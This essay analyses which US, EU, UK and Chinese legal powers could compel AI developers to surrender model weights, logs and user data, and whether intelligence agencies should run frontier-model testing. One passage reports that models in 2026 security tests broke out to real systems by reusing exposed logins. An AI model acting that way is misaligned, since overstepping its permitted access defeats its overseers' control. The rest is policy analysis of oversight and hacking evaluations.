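Congress widened the definition of a provider in April 2024, after the surveillance court ruled that one company, reportedly a data-centre operator, fell outside it. The law now also covers any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. Congress exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the type of company in the court case. However, that type is officially secret, and the promise does not bind later administrations.

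The law arguably covered AI companies with public chatbots even before 2024, because the older definition already included remote computing services. The 2024 wording makes that argument easier and extends it to the data centre that hosts the model. A prompt is text sent over a wire, which is roughly how US law defines an electronic communication, so the government could make a plausible case for collecting a foreign user's chatbot conversations. An American's conversations would be harder to collect this way, because an American talking to a chatbot is not writing to a foreign target.

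Section 702 lapsed for the first time on 12 June 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) attributes the lapse to a failed House vote (*Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*). Members of both parties had opposed a temporary extension (ABC News, 2026, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*). Democratic support for renewal collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to run the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

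Despite the lapse, existing court orders let the NSA and other agencies continue the surveillance until 17 March 2027. It is less clear whether the government could serve a directive during this period on a company that had never received one, and some AI developers may never have.

In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew the law before the newly elected Congress took office. One plan was to attach an extension to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the law, wanted major changes first, and privacy advocates have long sought a warrant requirement. The definition of a provider matters at least as much for AI companies, because an extension without changes would keep the 2024 wording.

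Outsiders cannot tell whether any AI company has received a letter or a directive. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish the combined number of the two as a range that starts at zero, so either company may have received none. A single directive can cover many accounts.

An agency can avoid these rules by buying data from a broker. Guariglia urged Congress to pass a bill that would stop the government from buying personal data it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed it in 2024 by 219 to 199, but it did not become law.

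### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes the Act's Title VII power to gather information from its much stronger Title I power to command production.

In a 2023 order, President Biden used Title VII to make AI developers report on their training runs, their attempts to break their own models' safeguards, and who held their models' weights and how they were protected. Companies did not have to hand over a copy of the weights. Trump later rescinded the order, but Title VII still allows officials to demand information and to inspect a company's records, premises and property. They must first define the purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data.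 If the company asks for confidentiality, officials may not disclose what they obtain unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, though this limits publication more than use inside the government.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government have its orders filled before other customers' orders, and the government uses this power routinely. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions the president chooses. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used these broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Courts have rarely examined these powers.

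No judge approves an order in advance, and a company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. Rozenshtein expects a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. The act was due to expire in December 2026, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026). In September, Trump had cited it as one of the laws that already let the government deal with AI threats, but experts warned that nobody had tested it against frontier models.

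### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, US officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to use Anthropic's model Claude without the company's agreement, and to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until that Friday to agree.

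Rozenshtein pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic's product as a danger to military systems and the other assumed the military could not do without it. But the Pentagon did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour, and other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. Lawfare reported that the administration then apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act in favour of the supply-chain designation and a government-wide ban. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

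Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and courts have struck down one designation and upheld the other. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down the first, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted the Pentagon's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

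On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

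If the September ruling stands, it should not automatically cover a developer that refuses to open its logs to an inspector. The majority was concerned with the reliability of software inside the Pentagon's own systems, and refusing an inspection is little evidence about that. Yet a developer that also sells to the Pentagon could not be sure that officials would treat the two matters separately. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

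The government meanwhile continued to use Anthropic's technology. The company had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Gizmodo's *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic*. The engineers were adapting models for the agency, but it was unclear whether they also helped with operations against foreign adversaries.

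The Commerce Department also put pressure on Anthropic through an export-control directive, which the company received on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said other public models could find the same minor software flaws.

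The department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for and address security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. The export restrictions thus led to a promise to share information about misuse. How much this matters depends on whether the company's reports describe methods or name users, and on which agency receives them.

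The directive could also lead companies to collect more user data. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to verify users' nationality. Such checks would create identity records that investigators could later demand.

### The European Union

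The EU's AI Act gives its main powers over general-purpose models to the European Commission, a civilian body. The Commission can require documents and information under Article 91, and it can evaluate a model under Article 92 if that information is insufficient or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can use these powers to obtain weights, logs and test results, and user data where an evaluation needs it. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

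The Commission needs no judge's approval, though the EU's Court of Justice can review its fines. The company may generally discuss a request in public. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, and delete it once they no longer need it. But the article does not override any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law, so national police may still be able to obtain the Commission's files.

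The act also excludes national security, which remains the responsibility of each member state. As a result, an intelligence service cannot use Article 92, and the act does not limit what a French or German service may demand under its own country's surveillance law.

In criminal cases, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026, lets judicial authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to produce stored data, normally within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. A judge or court must issue or approve any order for the content of communications. The regulation covers services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, so whether it applies to a chatbot depends on whether a court considers saved conversations a defining feature of the chatbot.

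### China and the United Kingdom

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to cooperate with inspections. Providers must explain the source, scale and type of their training data, the rules for labelling it, and how their algorithms work. They must also supply necessary "technical, data and other support". The internet regulator leads this work, but the police also have supervisory powers. Officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

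The National Intelligence Law of 2017 goes further. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work in accordance with the law and to keep what they learn of it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence bodies, which include parts of the police and the military, ask for the help they need. The law does not list the material they can request or require a judge's approval. The phrase "in accordance with the law" and the law's ban on abuse of power are possible grounds for refusal, but a company would have difficulty using either, since it could not discuss the request publicly and has no independent court to hear a challenge.

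Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 applies to "telecommunications operators", a term that includes services that help people create, manage or store communications. An AI chatbot plausibly qualifies, even if the company is American. Intelligence agencies and some police forces can obtain a warrant to intercept conversations, including stored ones. Separate authorisations let a wider range of public bodies obtain records about communications, but not their content.

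The act also allows "equipment interference", the legal term for hacking. A warrant can cover communications and "any other information" on a computer, which could include logs, test results and model weights. A minister or senior police officer issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, normally a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it except in urgent cases. The company must usually keep the warrant secret. Agencies may copy and share the material only as far as their authorised purposes require, but those purposes include national security in general.

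The home secretary can also require an operator to maintain technical capabilities for surveillance, a power Britain has used against Apple. An agreement with the United States, in force since 2022, lets British authorities serve orders for data directly on American companies in serious criminal cases, provided the orders do not target people in the United States.

Britain has no dedicated AI statute, and its government has not committed to a date for one. British intelligence agencies can therefore compel an AI company to help them, but the country's AI Security Institute can test the safety of the company's models only if the company agrees.

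### The powers compared

| Power | Who may use it | What it can reach | Judge's approval | May the company speak? | Limits on later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US search warrant | Police and prosecutors | User data; logs, test results and possibly weights as evidence of a crime | Yes | Yes, unless a judge forbids it | Terms of the warrant; challenge at trial |
| US subpoena | Prosecutors and many agencies | Account details; company logs and test results | Usually only if challenged | Usually | Secrecy rules for grand-jury material |
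| US national security letter | FBI | Account details and contact records | Only if challenged | Usually not | Sharing only with agencies for which it is clearly relevant |
| US Section 702 directive | Attorney general and director of national intelligence; the NSA collects | Foreign users' conversations and account data | Of yearly rules, not of each target | No | Court-approved rules on keeping, sharing and searching |
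| Defense Production Act, Title I | President and departments | Products and services; weights disputed | No | Yes, unless classified | Few, apart from contract terms |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | President and departments | Logs, test results, information about weights | No | Yes, unless classified | Confidentiality, which the president can lift |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | European Commission | Weights, logs, test results; user data if needed | No, but courts review fines | Generally | Confidentiality, necessity and deletion |
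| China's generative AI rules | Internet regulator, police and other ministries | Explanations of models and data; possibly all four kinds | No | No general ban | Confidentiality |
| China's National Intelligence Law | State security, police and military intelligence | Unspecified; possibly all four kinds | No | No | General ban on abuse and leaks |
| UK interception warrant | Intelligence agencies and some police | Conversations | Yes, after a minister | No | Copying and sharing only for authorised purposes |
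| UK equipment interference warrant | Intelligence agencies and police | Any information on a computer, possibly weights | Yes, after a minister or police chief | Usually not | Copying and sharing only for authorised purposes |

### Could a government compel a copy of the weights?

American surveillance law offers the weakest basis for demanding a model's weights, because Section 702 and national security letters concern customers' communications and records, and weights are neither. A search warrant offers a stronger one. If prosecutors had probable cause to believe that a particular model had broken into a company's network, they could argue that its weights were evidence because investigators would need to run the model to reproduce what it did. A judge might instead let them run it on the developer's computers. This argument applies only to a model connected to a crime, so it could not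 support routine inspection.

The Defense Production Act is the most likely basis for a broader demand. The government could argue that it wanted an existing model on new terms, and rely on the act's broad power to allocate materials and services. Anthropic or OpenAI could answer that it sells access to its best models but never the weights, so the government was demanding a product the company does not supply. The regulations normally let a company reject such an order unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein doubts that the act clearly allows the government to compel new products, and notes that the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of claims to vast powers based on ambiguous wording.

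The company's position would be even stronger if officials wanted a version of the model retrained to remove its safeguards, as many testers do. Rozenshtein considers a retrained model much more like a new product than the same model under a different contract is. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled free speech question if courts came to regard training decisions as editorial choices.

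Title VII avoids the argument about products because it lets officials obtain information and inspect property. Weights are literally information, but reading the word to include them would turn a power to gather facts about industry into a power to acquire its most valuable assets, and the 2023 order did not rely on that reading. Inspecting the weights on the company's premises would fit the text better than taking a copy.

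The US Constitution might let the government copy a model's weights but require it to pay the company for them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it takes them for public use. For the weights of a leading model, that compensation could reach billions of dollars.

Outside the United States, the EU has the most explicit rule. The Commission's regulation of July 2026 mentions access to weights, but the access must suit the evaluation, and an evaluation on the developer's own computers will often be enough. In Britain, an equipment interference warrant could in principle authorise an agency to copy weights, if a minister and a judicial commissioner accepted that this was necessary and proportionate. China's intelligence law is open-ended enough to cover weights, but this matters less in practice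 because several leading Chinese developers already publish theirs.

An American court would probably have to decide the matter quickly. When the government demands steel or priority service, a company can reasonably comply under protest and sue afterwards, because a judge can later stop deliveries or award money. Model weights, however, only have to be delivered once. A judge could order the agency to delete them, but the company would have no sure way to check that every copy was gone, especially on a classified network. To keep control of the model, the company would need a court to suspend the order before the transfer, or it would have to refuse and risk prosecution.

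## The case for giving the task to security agencies

The case for security agencies has four premises. These agencies know more than anyone else in government about the gravest dangers of advanced AI, such as hacking and weapons design. Officials need secret information to judge those dangers. Test results and model weights are safe only with cleared staff in secure buildings. And AI is improving too quickly for a civilian body to acquire the necessary expertise, clearances and facilities in time.

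These premises reinforce each other because a single check can depend on all of them. If a developer thinks its new model can break into the control systems of power stations, whoever checks this has to know how good the defences are and whether foreign hackers can already get in without the model. A model that gives those hackers nothing new is less urgent. The check would also produce a record of working attacks, which needs better protection than an ordinary office has. The NSA already has people who break into such systems, reports on foreign hackers, and networks with no connection to the internet. A civilian body would have to borrow all three or spend years building its own, and developers would go on releasing models in the meantime.

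In May 2026, while the administration was arguing over who should test AI models, the national cyber director proposed an evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies. In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Uren (2026) thinks this makes sense because the intelligence agencies have deep expertise in both cybersecurity and AI. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told a conference that month that the NSA was "where our real computational brains are". He said it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*).

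Himes was arguing for access, though, not control. He called the models hacking tools, which suggests he had in mind an agency that would use them at least as much as one that would judge them. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role, and thought officials "across the government" should be looking at what the models can do.

### Expertise

Security agencies arguably know hacking best. The NSA attacks foreign networks and defends classified American ones, so its staff can compare a model's work with that of skilled human attackers and defenders.

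The claim is weaker for weapons. Uren points out that AI companies also worry about models that could help somebody make biological or chemical weapons, which is not the NSA's field. In the United States, much of the expertise on nuclear weapons is in the Energy Department's laboratories, and much of the expertise on dangerous diseases is in public health agencies. ODNI used to have separate centres for cyber threats and for counterproliferation and biosecurity. Tulsi Gabbard, who ran the office until June 2026, eliminated both, according to The Washington Times (2026). Other intelligence agencies may still employ some of the experts, but the proposed evaluation centre could not have counted on finding them within ODNI.

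Uren's main objection is that AI could affect the whole economy, so no single agency has the expertise to review a model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine, among other things, whether a chatbot makes people addicted or encourages self-harm, and an intelligence service has no particular knowledge of either. It may also have little advantage with models that escape their developers' control. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems outside the tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Explaining how they got in took no rare knowledge of hacking, but it was harder to explain why the models had tried and why nobody had stopped them, which requires understanding how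 developers train and confine AI agents.

The choice of tester also affects what gets tested. The June order gave the NSA a leading role and limited the classified test to hacking. Officials might have settled on hacking before they chose the NSA. Either way, an agency chosen for its expertise in one field is unlikely to notice what it is missing in others.

### Secrecy

The June order made the test for models classified, evidently on the view that judging a model takes secret information. Even Hickok, a critic of the order, grants that the government has a reason to classify the test.

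But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which belongs to a civilian department, has published results from a demanding test of this kind. On 1 December 2026 it reported how three OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range" (a simulated network for practising attacks). The range imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, intrusion-detection software, and a separate workstation for administrators. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute planted no route into the network, although it had done so in an earlier, easier range.

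Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no account on it. The testers gave it only the goal of taking control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Both successful models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools.

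AISI could also compare the results with a public threshold. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra this rating in November, and AISI concluded that its own results supported the rating for both Astra models. Anyone can read the definition and the results and disagree, which nobody outside government can do with the NSA's threshold.

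The institute also published the weaknesses of its test, which *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A Windows feature that helps protect login details was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The software had no security updates from September 2026 or later. Most awkwardly, the testers had misconfigured a router, so the models could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. Readers can discount the result accordingly. If the NSA's classified test had a similar fault, a developer who received the "covered" label would have no way to find out.

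Private evaluators publish results too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for attacks on real software and hardware that require a model to find previously unknown flaws. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the tasks Irregular calls easy, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top category. The difficulty labels are rough, since both models did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. Still, the scores show a large increase in ability without revealing how to carry out an attack.

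Defenders of the agencies have two good replies. First, AISI's test does not show that a civilian body can manage alone, because the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, reviewed the security design of Zero Energy, which the private security firm SpecterOps helped build. Second, Zero Energy is a fictional company that differs from real targets. It is small, has no real users, and keeps everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. Finding out whether a model could get into a particular military network, or whether it can do more than China's hackers already can, requires information that governments have reason to hide.

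Officials need secret information to judge what a model could do to particular targets and how much it would add to what enemies can already do, but far less of it to measure the model's general ability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre appears comfortable with this division. After AISI published its test results, the centre used them to urge organisations to reconsider their risks, which it could hardly have done if the test had been secret.

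### Custody

In the letter asking for CAISI's reports to resume, Senator Budd's office also warned against ignoring the risk that adversaries will steal American technology. The concern is reasonable, since thieves could use both model weights and test logs. Intelligence agencies keep their classified networks physically separate from the internet and screen the people who use them. Few civilian offices do either to the same degree.

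Even so, two of these agencies have lost almost exactly this kind of material. One is the NSA, whose hacking tools a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing in August 2016. The following April the group released EternalBlue, which exploits a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Within weeks the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. In June the NotPetya attack also used it and did billions of dollars of damage. The American and British governments blame North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

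In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools and documents. Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, had leaked them, and a court later sentenced him to 40 years in prison. Schulte had held a security clearance, so screening had not prevented the leak. An internal CIA review called the unit's everyday security "woefully lax" and found that staff shared administrators' passwords. The reviewers thought the agency might never have noticed the loss if WikiLeaks had not published the material.

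These leaks are a close comparison for AI testing, although they are old and both agencies have had reason to improve since. A model that passes a hard hacking test may leave behind a working attack on software that people use, which is the sort of thing the Shadow Brokers published. An agency that tested every leading model would collect many such attacks in one place.

A breach that came to light in November 2026 is weaker evidence. Hackers got into a system that several intelligence agencies use to analyse public and commercial information, affecting the CIA, ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They apparently used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released that year, and investigators suspected China but were not sure. People familiar with the breach said it had not put classified material at risk, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies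 suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). We can therefore learn little from it about how safe weights would be on a classified network.

The hack of an unclassified intelligence system matters more for everything around the model weights than for the weights themselves. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quotes Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress, who pointed out that intruders could learn what analysts were searching for, and so what American intelligence cares about and overlooks. Officials running the June review have emailed developers about which partners may have a model early, presumably outside the classified networks. A spy who read those emails would learn which companies are about to receive a powerful hacking tool. Police systems are vulnerable too. That same month, Trump appeared to confirm that hackers had broken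 into the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country use to share information about suspects.

None of this shows that civilian bodies would do better. The Department of Agriculture also found an intrusion in the same month. A small testing unit with valuable files would be an attractive target. If the government has to store a working attack or model weights, a classified network is probably the best place for them.

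The government often doesn't need to hold a model's weights, because auditors can test the model on the developer's computers. The developer has to guard the weights there anyway, and a second copy would give thieves another target. The need for secure storage is therefore a better argument for letting a security agency store dangerous findings than for sending it the model.

### Time

Testers are under real time pressure. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform hacking and cyber-defence within months rather than years, Martin reports. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and OpenAI's models beat it the first time they were tested. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". At this rate,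 any tester, civilian or not, will have to keep replacing its tests.

American civilian bodies are poorly equipped to do this testing. CAISI has a small budget and, as of November, no permanent head. In October 2025 the Commerce Department dismissed several hundred people, including some at NIST, CAISI's parent body, though a judge temporarily blocked the dismissals, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). CISA, which shares responsibility for the classified test, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). These are serious reasons for a government that needs a capable tester next month to turn to the NSA.

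The intelligence agencies have problems too, however. ODNI, the proposed home for the evaluation centre, had about 2,000 employees in January 2025 and little more than half that number by July 2026. It lost about 200 of them after 1 June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). Many had been on loan from the CIA and other agencies and returned to them, so the government kept some of their expertise. But ODNI was an odd choice to host a centre that needed more experts when it was sending experts away. The NSA escaped the worst cuts, though the Brennan Center notes that a political purge of its leadership in 2025 could make it harder for the agency to organise the testing.

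Secure buildings also take time to equip. In May 2026 a shortage of advanced chips was keeping the NSA, the CIA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. These versions needed a powerful Nvidia chip that runs only in data centres with special liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), carrying the *New York Times*' account, reports that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to address the shortage. Congress still had to agree, and even with the money the agencies faced a significant delay, because companies cannot quickly upgrade commercial or unclassified data centres to handle classified work. The agencies could test models on unclassified networks instead, but that would risk exposing secrets and give up the protection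 that was supposed to justify giving them the task.

CAISI, a civilian body, had already done much of what supporters of the agencies say a civilian body could not do in time. By May, Uren points out, it had a head start in building the expertise and infrastructure for testing models. Its weakness since then comes largely from decisions by the same administration that prefers the NSA, and the administration or Congress could reverse those decisions. The Brennan Center wants Congress to consider funding an independent testing authority. A new authority would take years to set up, so the shortage of time is a fair argument for relying on the NSA at first, but not for making the arrangement permanent.

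### Advice or control

To the extent that the premises hold, security agencies must contribute to testing AI models. A government that ignored what the NSA knows about hacking, or what the CIA knows about foreign weapons programmes, would test badly. But a security agency can lend staff, share intelligence, review test designs and store the most dangerous results while another body decides what the results mean.

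In Britain's test of the OpenAI models, the National Cyber Security Centre advised on the design, and AISI tested the models and published the results. Uren argues for a similar arrangement in the United States, saying that intelligence agencies should "obviously be involved" but should not be responsible for the whole assessment.

To justify giving the agencies control, a supporter also has to argue that they cannot contribute properly without it. The best reason to think so is that agencies guard their secrets. If the NSA learned from a spy that a foreign government was about to use a certain kind of attack, it might refuse to tell a civilian tester, who would then misjudge a model that was good at that attack. Or the NSA might share its conclusion but withhold the reasons. The civilian body would then have to take the conclusion on trust, and would have only formal control.

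Governments can reduce this difficulty by clearing some of the civilian staff to see the intelligence. CAISI's agreements already allow for testing in classified environments. Working through civilian staff would still take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, and a determined agency could probably still withhold something. The advantage is that the agency would have to persuade someone who has no use for the model as a weapon.

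An agency also does not have to judge models in order to use them. In May, according to the *New York Times*, the NSA was about to secure its continued use of Anthropic's models through a classified contract. The contract would bar the agency from using the models on Americans' data, and officials said the intelligence agencies were comfortable with such limits. A purchase, on terms the seller had negotiated, could therefore meet Himes's demand for access.

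Under the June order, the NSA's director decides and other officials advise, which reverses the British arrangement. The NSA's director must consult only a few people before labelling a model, including the national cyber director. In November Trump ousted the cyber director and named Jay Clayton as the acting replacement. Clayton already oversees the NSA as director of national intelligence.

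## Information taken for one purpose and used for another

Secondary use means using information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. If a civilian regulator holds an AI company's logs, an intelligence service that wants them has to ask the regulator or the company, and either may refuse. But an intelligence service that carried out the inspection itself already has the logs, and its analysts can search them for a spy or a drug dealer without asking anyone outside the service.

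The rules sometimes let agencies use information for a new purpose. American prosecutors must give defendants evidence that might help them, so the FBI searches its intelligence files for such evidence. It made 1,081 such searches about Americans in the year to November 2025, up from 113 the year before, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The agencies collected the material to learn about foreign threats, but few people would object to using it to help an innocent defendant.

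The purposes of surveillance can also widen step by step. Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies, dates from 2008. For years the surveillance court approved its use for three subjects: foreign governments, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. In 2024 Congress added the international drug trade. It also required that at least one agency be able to search the collected communications to screen foreigners who apply to travel to the United States. Congress had reasons for both changes, but a visa applicant who once wrote to a surveillance target could now be refused a visa over messages that an agency collected for another purpose.

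Some NSA staff have broken the rules outright by using the agency's systems to look up their partners. In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, sent Senator Charles Grassley a list of 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse since the start of 2003. One employee had targeted a foreign phone number found in her husband's phone because she suspected him of an affair. A member of the armed forces searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, an American, on the first day of having access. Reviewers caught that search within days, but several other cases came to light only because the employee confessed. Twelve cases in a decade are few for such a large agency, but others may have gone undetected.

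Most of the violations in the American record came from staff who were doing their ordinary work and misunderstood the rules or didn't check them. These violations don't fit neatly into any of the descriptions above.

### National security letters

Before October 2001 the FBI could send a national security letter only if specific facts suggested that the customer was a foreign power or its agent. Congress then lowered the standard to relevance to an investigation and let the heads of all 56 field offices sign the letters. The FBI made about 8,500 requests in 2000 and about 56,000 in 2004. The share that concerned investigations of Americans and other "U.S. persons" rose from 39% in 2003 to 53% in 2005.

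Congress ordered an audit by the inspector general of the Justice Department (DOJ), which includes the FBI. Inspectors general work inside a department but investigate it independently and also report to Congress. Glenn Fine, then the inspector general, reported the results to lawmakers in *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Requests* (Fine, 2007). His staff interviewed over 100 people and read 77 investigation files, containing 293 national security letters, at four field offices that used the letters heavily. They found 22 possible violations that the FBI had not reported. The entire FBI had identified only 26 over the three years the audit covered. Some agents, for example, had sent letters after the investigation lapsed or had asked for full credit reports when the law did not allow it.

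The auditors chose the files by judgement, not at random, so nobody can apply the rate they found precisely to the roughly 143,000 requests made in those years. But Fine saw no reason to think the four offices were unusual.

The audit also found that a headquarters unit had used more than 700 "exigent letters" to obtain records from three phone companies. The letters typically cited an emergency and promised that subpoenas were on the way, but there was sometimes no emergency, and nobody had requested the subpoenas. Fine blamed carelessness, confusion and poor supervision for the violations and found no deliberate misuse. The American Civil Liberties Union's *5 Myths About the Bush Administration's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) disagrees, arguing that the headquarters unit knowingly went around the law. The ACLU has a point about the exigent letters, because confusion hardly explains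 the same false statement several hundred times. Some people who signed the form letter may not have known that it was false, though.

The audit is good evidence that the FBI collected records improperly, but it does not measure their later use for other purposes. The FBI put the records into large databases and shared reports based on them with other agencies. It did not label the records by origin, so Fine's staff could not find out how often anyone had passed them on or used them in a criminal case.

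### Bulk phone records

From 2006 the surveillance court ordered phone companies to give the NSA records of an enormous number of American calls, nearly all made by people with no link to terrorism. As a condition, the court allowed analysts to start a search only from a number that the agency reasonably suspected of a connection to a terrorist group. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The NSA explained that no one there had fully understood how the system worked.

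The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, published a study of the phone records in January 2014. It had access to classified material and examined the 12 cases the government offered as successes. It found none in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to a Somali militant group, but the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

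The NSA argued that a search that found nothing was also useful, because it suggested that a foreign plot had no American branch. The board did not think this justified keeping everyone's records. It also found the programme unlawful, by three votes to two. Congress passed a law in 2015 that ended the bulk collection.

### FBI searches for Americans

The FBI does both police and intelligence work, so its searches of Section 702 material are the closest match to an AI inspector that also has other duties. The material includes messages that Americans sent to foreign targets. The FBI receives material on about 3% of all targets, and its staff may search it for an American's name or email address without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

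Justice Department lawyers check samples of these searches, and from about 2016 they found increasing violations. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that many FBI staff fundamentally misunderstood the rule. Staff often ran "batch jobs", in which one justification covers a long list of names, so a single mistake could produce thousands of improper searches. In 2018 the surveillance court held that the FBI's practice violated the law and the Constitution.

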